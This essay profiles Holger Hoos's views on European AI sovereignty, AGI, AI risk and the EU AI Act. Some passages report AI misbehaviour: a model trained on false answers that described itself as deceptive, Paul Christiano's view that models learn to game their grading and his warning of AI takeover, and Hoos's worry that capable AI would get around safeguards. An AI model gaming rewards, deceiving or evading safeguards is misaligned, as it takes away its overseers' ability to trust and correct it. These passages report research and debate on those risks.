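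By November 2026 European leaders sounded much like Hoos. German chancellor Friedrich Merz called digital sovereignty in AI "a truly existential question" and said Germany should build its own technology, from hardware to software (Stanciuc, *Chancellor Friedrich Merz says Germany and Europe must build their own AI*, 2026). A month earlier, though, Amazon and Nvidia were among the companies that pledged more than 225 billion euros of investment at a summit. On 13 November, EU leaders met in Dublin with Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and discussed building up the industry and developing the technology responsibly (Euronews, *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry*, 2026).

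On 30 November the EU's AI envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *EU-KI-Gesandter* (2026). If so, a treaty organisation that took as long to set up as CERN did would come too late.

### What "AI made in Europe" should be like

Hoos wants Europe to develop human-centred AI, not a copy of ChatGPT. He explained to Scholl that human-centred AI helps people solve problems they cannot solve without it, for example in medicine and climate research. It should not compromise people's privacy or lead to lethal autonomous weapons. It should also be trustworthy, which in EU usage means lawful, ethical and robust. The technology site heise titled its June 2025 podcast with him "Europe's chance is trustworthy AI".

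He told Science|Business that a European model should be transparent and open source, and combine text with pictures and video. He said its developers should train it on many languages without being "predatory" towards artists and writers, and avoid the "scandalous" exploitation of low-paid workers, such as the Kenyans who helped train ChatGPT. Science|Business warned that a public project with so many demands on it might never produce anything.

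Auto-WEKA, a program Hoos co-developed that chooses a learning algorithm and its settings, is one example of what human-centred AI can look like. A doctor who has never studied machine learning could use it to build a model that predicts complications from patient records. The program extends the doctor's abilities, and the doctor still decides on the treatment. But it can also replace a data scientist whom the hospital might have hired to do that work.

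Hoos told Scholl that his group aims to get similar results from machine learning while using 50 to 90% fewer resources. If only European researchers made these savings, they could make up for much of Europe's shortage of computers. The United States has about 15 times the EU's computing capacity. A 50% saving would shrink the effective gap to 7.5 times, and a 90% saving would shrink it to 1.5 times. But Hoos's group usually publishes its software as open source, so American companies can make the same savings, which would bring the gap back to 15 times. Efficiency is good for the climate and for small laboratories, but it gives Europe a lasting advantage only if Europeans keep their methods secret, which Hoos does not want.

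He has also asked the German government for more computers. In 2023 he and 18 other experts met in Aachen at a summit of Humboldt professors in AI and drew up seven recommendations for the government. These ranged from general research funding to AI computing and data centres, according to JARA's *Summit Meeting of Alexander von Humboldt Professors*. The professors said that merely building on existing infrastructure would not be enough. The government was slow to satisfy Hoos, who was still calling for a very large European AI computing centre in *Handelsblatt* in February 2024. Germany now aims to quadruple its AI computing power by 2030. This is consistent with the recommendations, but there is no sign that they prompted it.

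### Will customers pay for trust?

Hoos's plan depends on buyers valuing trustworthiness, since Europe is unlikely to win on scale. In a 2025 interview summarized in JARA's *Disillusionment in the US*, Hoos warned of an AI bubble and saw AI's main potential in systems that assist people, which he considered an opportunity for Europe. Lennart Kuhn of DFKI told Kaufmann that European providers such as Mistral could gain an advantage through data sovereignty, regulatory compliance, transparency and control over infrastructure.

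The Centre for Future Generations cites a finding by the consultancy Deloitte that organisations which consider AI results reliable are 24% more likely to adopt AI. For example, if 50% of sceptical organisations adopted it, 62% of the others would. But some organisations may consider AI reliable because they already use it and like the results. The finding is also not specific to European AI, and a buyer who wants reliable results may well find them in an American model.

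Buyers' behavior is less encouraging for Hoos. *How the EU became a digital colony* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that the EU's digital economy runs largely on infrastructure under American control. In a survey by the consultancy BCG and the data company Statista in April and May 2026, European companies broadly agreed that sovereignty matters. But Kirschniak, Rulf and colleagues found in *How AI Sovereignty Is Reshaping Europe's Technology Strategy* that the companies differed sharply on what it should achieve, which makes it hard to design a product for them.

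The gap in economic value between the output of the best models and that of merely good ones has also widened substantially over the past year, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026). If a better model saves a company an extra hour of an engineer's time every day, a certificate of trustworthiness will not compensate for using a worse one. *Vertrauenswürdige KI Made in Germany und Europe*, a German study, examines whether the label is a distinguishing feature or a sales trick, and calls the aim legitimate but the debate a politically motivated niche.

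Since June 2026, however, European providers have been able to offer protection against an order from the US government, which American providers cannot match even with a better model. A hospital or a power company might accept a somewhat weaker model in return for that protection. This is a narrower kind of trust than Hoos has in mind, and probably easier to sell.

### Other routes to sovereignty

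Many people who share Hoos's worry would rather back private companies. Mistral raised about 1.7 billion euros in 2025, at a valuation of nearly 12 billion. Bernhard Rohleder, head of the German digital industry association Bitkom, told Kaufmann that "a great deal can be achieved with €12 billion", and asked for less regulation and for governments to become major customers. But the 12 billion is what investors think Mistral is worth, not money it can spend. The 1.7 billion it raised is about the cost of the seven computing sites that Hoos found inadequate, so his doubts that such companies have enough money still look reasonable.

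In September 2026, a group including former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager and the economists Philippe Aghion and Monika Schnitzer gave a far higher estimate of the investment needed. Schnitzer said Europe needs 45 gigawatts of extra power for data centres by 2030, and around 1.3 trillion euros of investment, to avoid depending on foreign powers for this infrastructure. medianet's *Experten legen Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb vor* (2026) quotes her saying that European companies cannot manage this alone. She therefore wants the EU to attract more foreign investment, whereas Hoos wants public money. But the 10 billion euros he proposed for his centre in 2023 is less than 1% of her figure, so the centre could only be part of the solution.

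Open-weight models are a cheaper option. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. No government can switch off a copy that is already on a European machine. Von Thun, in *What Europe 2031 gets wrong*, favours efficient open-source models designed around European values and industrial strengths, which is close to what Hoos wants. But Dubach (2026) points out in *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?* that users still need chips, cloud services and updates. A foreign model would also reflect its makers' values, so downloading one would not meet CLAIRE's cultural objection.

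Ginis and colleagues reject the idea of a European model that could compete with the best. They argue that the best models help to build their successors, so the leaders' advantage keeps growing, and that a government that reserves its best AI for Americans is unlikely to sell others the chips to train a rival. They want Europe to negotiate guaranteed access to American models, with the models running on European soil and emergency rules that do not suddenly exclude allies. To make the United States keep its word, Europe would use its strengths in the chip industry, such as ASML and the Belgian research centre Imec, and develop new strengths. The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* likewise defines sovereignty as "leverage and choice" rather than ownership. EuroStack (2026), a campaign for European digital infrastructure, replies that settling for access would make Europe a "tech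 vassal and colony".

Hoos answers people who think Europe cannot catch up by pointing to Airbus. He told the Humboldt Foundation that most experts gave it no chance against Boeing. But AI, unlike aircraft, can help design better versions of itself, and the US government controls the supply of chips that Europe can get nowhere else. The chips are the harder problem for Hoos, since a CERN for AI would need them too. However, Europe can rely on a promise of access only as far as it can enforce it, and a research centre whose work American companies needed would give Europe more bargaining power.

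## What does he think about AGI, AI risk and regulation?

Hoos believes that AI could in principle match all of human intelligence, and that society is not ready for it. In 2023 he said that research aimed at such AI should be illegal, and he signed a call to pause training the most powerful models. He also argued that language models would not reach that level, because he saw no way for them to learn rigorous reasoning. In 2026 AI models proved some of the hardest open conjectures in computer science.

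### What counts as AGI

In August 2025, a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-5, Hoos and two other researchers answered journalists' questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the transcript, *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?* (Science Media Center Germany, 2025), he defines AGI as AI that covers the full range of human intelligence, including emotional intelligence. He said every existing system was very far from meeting that standard.

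He objected to a looser use of "AGI" for any system that people can use for many different purposes, which he would call general-purpose AI. Even the developers of such systems don't know exactly what the systems can do, so it would be hard to tell whether one had reached AGI.

His own definition is clearer but also not easy to test. At an earlier briefing, in December 2023, he suggested two signs to look for (Science Media Center Germany, *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?*, 2023). One was a convincing pass in the Turing test, in which a judge talks to a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The other was fully autonomous driving, given that almost any 17-year-old can learn to drive. He thought AI was far from either.

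Since then, language models have passed five-minute versions of the Turing test, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. Both happened sooner than Hoos had led journalists to expect, though neither amounts to AGI in his sense, because neither system can do the other's task.

AI may also be close to emotional intelligence. Thilo Hagendorff, who studies the ethics of generative AI at the University of Stuttgart, spoke at the 2025 briefing about tests of "theory of mind", which measure whether someone can work out what other people believe or intend. He said language models had completely failed these tests about five years earlier, but he now rated them as superhuman. A written test, though, covers only part of what Hoos means by emotional intelligence.

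### Can language models reason?

Hoos's main doubt was about logic, at which he considered GPT-5 very bad compared with people. That was already too harsh, because in July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

His practical example was people who could barely program using language models to write software, some of which was going into live use. He called this a "fatal" problem. He said that studies of models before GPT-5 had found serious weaknesses in the correctness, security and efficiency of their code. A beginner who asks for a booking page, for instance, can see that it takes bookings, but not whether a stranger could delete them all by typing a database command into the name field.

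Hoos attributed this to how the models work. He argued that they are largely statistical, whereas proving a program correct or secure requires rules of logic. Automated reasoning programs already applied these rules far better than good teams of people. He saw no way for scaling or incremental improvement to ever give language models the same abilities, and expected that AI would need a drastic change of approach.

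Hagendorff acknowledged the weaknesses but thought they would pass. He said that if the trend of recent years continued, machine-written code would eventually be clearly better than human code. He also pointed to emergent abilities, which nobody foresaw and which appear as developers scale up models. His group had trained a model on false answers, such as Berlin for the capital of France. When they asked the model about itself, its answers described its behaviour as deceptive, although none of the training examples had been about that.

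The third researcher, the linguist Michael Franke of the University of Tübingen, was closer to Hoos's view. He said a chess player could learn the moves of a newly invented piece from two or three examples, while a small model trained on chess games would need almost complete retraining. Hagendorff, who considered the future completely open, replied that learning from a few examples was one of the abilities that had emerged in larger models. Hoos was not persuaded. He said current trends would not bring language models anywhere near what other AI methods could already do in logic and planning.

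His forecast failed within fourteen months. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (October 2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture is about how closely an algorithm can approximate the best solution to a hard problem. Suppose a company wants to split its staff between two offices to separate as many pairs of rivals as possible. If the best split separates 1,000 pairs, a standard algorithm can guarantee about 878. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more, say 890, is at least as hard as SAT, the problem on which Hoos wrote his thesis.

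Seven weeks later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. Aaronson (November 2026) describes them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs concern two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with the rows *a, b* and *c, d*, the determinant is *ad − bc* and the permanent is *ad + bc*. For a 20-by-20 table, each formula has about 2.4 × 10^18 terms, but a shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

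Hoos had ruled out incremental improvements as well as scaling, which weakens a reply he could make, that these models are more than scaled-up versions of GPT-5. Hagendorff had also named one of their likely ingredients, more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. The AI also did more than reassemble known arguments. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that its proof introduces a completely new construction.

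His point about reliability still holds. The proofs of both results come with versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. The AI models found the arguments, and Lean confirmed them. In 2023 Hoos had said that nobody had yet sensibly combined language models with existing strong reasoning systems, and this is one way to do it. It only partly vindicates him, because a proof checker contributes no ideas. But these results are not evidence that language models can replace the solvers that chip designers use.

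The same combination could help with code, since a model can write both a program and a proof that it meets its specification. Somebody still has to write the specification, and the beginner with the booking page doesn't have one. Hoos's warning about such users has therefore held up better than his forecast. The mathematical proofs don't show how secure ordinary AI-written code has become. The newest models are good at finding weaknesses, which helps careful programmers repair their code but also helps attackers exploit the code of less careful ones.

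### From a pause to a ban

In spring 2023 Hoos signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that works on extreme risks from technology. The letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Hoos told the Humboldt Foundation that he wanted to use the time to understand the weaknesses of current systems and work out what rules they needed. He would have preferred a longer pause but thought it unrealistic. The letter mattered to him because it had started a public debate on whether to let such technology "run wild".

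A pause would also have given Europe time to catch up, though Hoos did not give this as a reason. The leading companies did not pause. Kristian Kersting, a machine learning professor in Darmstadt, said at the December 2023 briefing that Elon Musk had wanted a six-month pause and had his own system ready when the six months were over.

At the same briefing, Hoos said that research that aims to create AGI "should be banned", however close or distant the goal, because society was nowhere near ready to handle it responsibly. He compared such research to human cloning, saying that in Germany nobody would fund cloning research, no public institution would employ a scientist to do it, and probably no biotechnology company would either.

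One of his reasons was inequality. Hoos asked how many people would still work in Musk's factories if Musk had a robot that could do every job there. Even if everyone could spend the day on the beach, many would miss the sense of purpose they get from being useful.

He also worried that people could lose control of AI. He saw no technical reason why AI should stop improving once it matched human abilities, and he doubted that built-in safeguards would hold, because intelligence makes it easier to get around them. This is close to the standard argument that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its control over its own future. Hoos compared the danger to an asteroid strike, which people should take seriously before they discover an asteroid three years from impact.

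Kersting objected that AGI was impossible if it meant a system that can solve every task, because logic shows that some true statements have no proof. This objection doesn't apply to AGI as Hoos defines it, which only has to match people, who can't prove those statements either. Kersting also feared that talk of AGI distracted from climate change and from the harm AI was already doing. Hoos shared this concern. He thought it wise for some researchers to study the risks of AGI, as some astronomers study asteroids, but said the subject must not dominate public debate.

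A more serious difficulty is enforcing the ban. Cloning a person is easy to recognise, but research on AGI uses much the same chips, data and methods as research on better chatbots, so a company could evade the ban by describing its goal differently. A ban in Germany or Europe alone would leave the work to the American companies Hoos does not want to depend on. His CERN for AI would face the problem too, because it would train its own large models and have to decide when to stop.

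At the 2025 briefing he did not repeat the call for a ban, but he was no less critical of AGI. He thought that whether AGI is possible depends partly on whether people are themselves a kind of mechanism, which he considered a question for philosophy, but he would not be surprised if it were possible. He found it more important to ask whether anyone should want AGI, and said that its arrival the day after tomorrow would be a catastrophe, "to put it mildly", for society and the economy.

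Hoos has said that the real dangers of the present are technological dependence and the misuse of relatively weak AI, not superintelligence. In 2023 he worried that people would use generative AI to manipulate the following year's elections, in which about two billion people could vote. The online magazine Telepolis interviewed him on this subject in June 2024, according to RWTH Aachen University's press kit. The headline gave his complaint that "we" had released AI systems into the world without understanding the risks well.

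He also sees a danger in overestimating AI. People tend to judge one another's education and ability by how well they speak, so a fluent chatbot seems more capable than it is. Hoos thinks even experts encourage this mistake when they talk about "the AI" as if it were a person, instead of an AI system or tool.

Alignment is the effort to make AI act in line with human values, and Hoos took up the ethicist Jessica Heesen's question of whose values those are. He saw no sign that OpenAI was trying to include a broad and diverse range of values. He did not think one could really expect that of a technology company, and he wanted society to debate the matter.

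But a company might choose good values for its AI and still fail to instil them. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, fears this. He thinks that models earn rewards in training for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. In Toronto in November 2026 he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell* (Forbes Australia, November 2026). If he is right, Hoos's asteroid is now about three years away. Hoos is not known to have revised his own expectations since the proofs of 2026.

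### The AI bubble

In an interview published on 2 September 2025, Hoos warned of an AI bubble. According to JARA, he said that language models and projects such as autonomous driving were not meeting expectations, and that this could put stock markets and public trust at risk.

The technical claim looked reasonable that summer. Franke had found no fundamental advance in GPT-5 and thought OpenAI was now mostly polishing its product. Hagendorff also noticed the disappointment but called it a mood swing and advised people to look at the trend over the past three or four years. The results of 2026 support Hagendorff's view.

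Many others gave the same financial warning as Hoos. In November 2025 the Oxford economist Carl-Benedikt Frey told the broadcaster DW that the enormous investment in AI infrastructure was based on the assumption that usage would surge, but several American surveys showed that adoption had fallen since the summer. Frey thought the bubble could burst unless lasting new uses appeared quickly.

Share prices nevertheless remained high. In August 2026 KfW (2026), Germany's state development bank, calculated that ten companies made up 38 to 42% of the share index it examined, compared with 25% at the peak of the dotcom bubble in 2000. Eight of the ten were broadly technology companies. The ratio of prices to profits was also approaching dotcom levels.

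Shares can crash even if the technology succeeds. For example, if a company's annual profit doubles but investors go from paying 40 euros for each euro of profit to paying 15, its shares lose a quarter of their value. Technology shares collapsed in 2000, even though the internet went on to transform the economy. So Hoos may still be right about the stock market, though probably not for the reason he gave.

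### The AI Act

Hoos favours regulating AI but has said little about the details of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. In 2023 he told the Humboldt Foundation that he expected the EU to finish it that year. Negotiators reached a political agreement that December, and the Act came into force in August 2024.

He argued that ensuring the safety of AI products "belongs in the hands of public authorities", because faulty software creates security risks and economic losses. In 2025, Hagendorff preferred evaluators without a conflict of interest, but did not think the state had to organise the testing yet, because he thought the dangers were probably not great enough.

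CLAIRE said in its 2023 statement that AI was "too important to leave to industry alone" and proposed public research as the remedy. Hoos has also campaigned much harder for public investment than for any particular rule.

The Act neither bans AGI research nor mentions AGI as a goal to avoid. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data. The strictest duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting incidents, apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk once training takes more than 10^25 calculations. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations per second, 10,000 chips reach the threshold in 29 days and 100,000 in three. The number of calculations is a crude measure of danger, but inspectors can check it more easily than a company's intentions, which Hoos's ban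 would depend on.

He has asked for more openness than the summary of training data that the Act requires. In 2023 he said that publishing a finished model was not enough, because outsiders would still not know what data its developers had used or how it would behave in an emergency. He wanted the whole development process to be transparent.

The Act's effect on research matters a great deal for his plans. The Act exempts systems and models that scientists develop solely for research, but the boundaries of this exemption are unclear. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) explains that researchers must first work out whether they are working with an AI system or model that the Act regulates, and then whether they count as its provider. The first step is hard because the Act defines "AI system" very broadly and differently from how AI researchers use the term.

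A doctoral student who trains a model to rank job applicants and only describes it in a paper is probably exempt. If her university then offers the software to employers, the university may become the provider of a high-risk system. The duties for such systems were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

The same boundary would apply to a CERN for AI, since Hoos wants companies to build products on its models. Once it released a large model for that purpose, it could no longer rely on the research exemption. Hoos pointed out in 2025 that a tiny organisation lacks the expertise and staff for careful testing. A large centre could provide these more easily than a university group. But neither he nor CAIRNE appears to have said publicly how the Act should treat such a centre, or whether the Act's rules for general-purpose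 models are too strict or too lax.

He demands that AI must not lead to lethal autonomous weapons, but the Act does not cover systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes.
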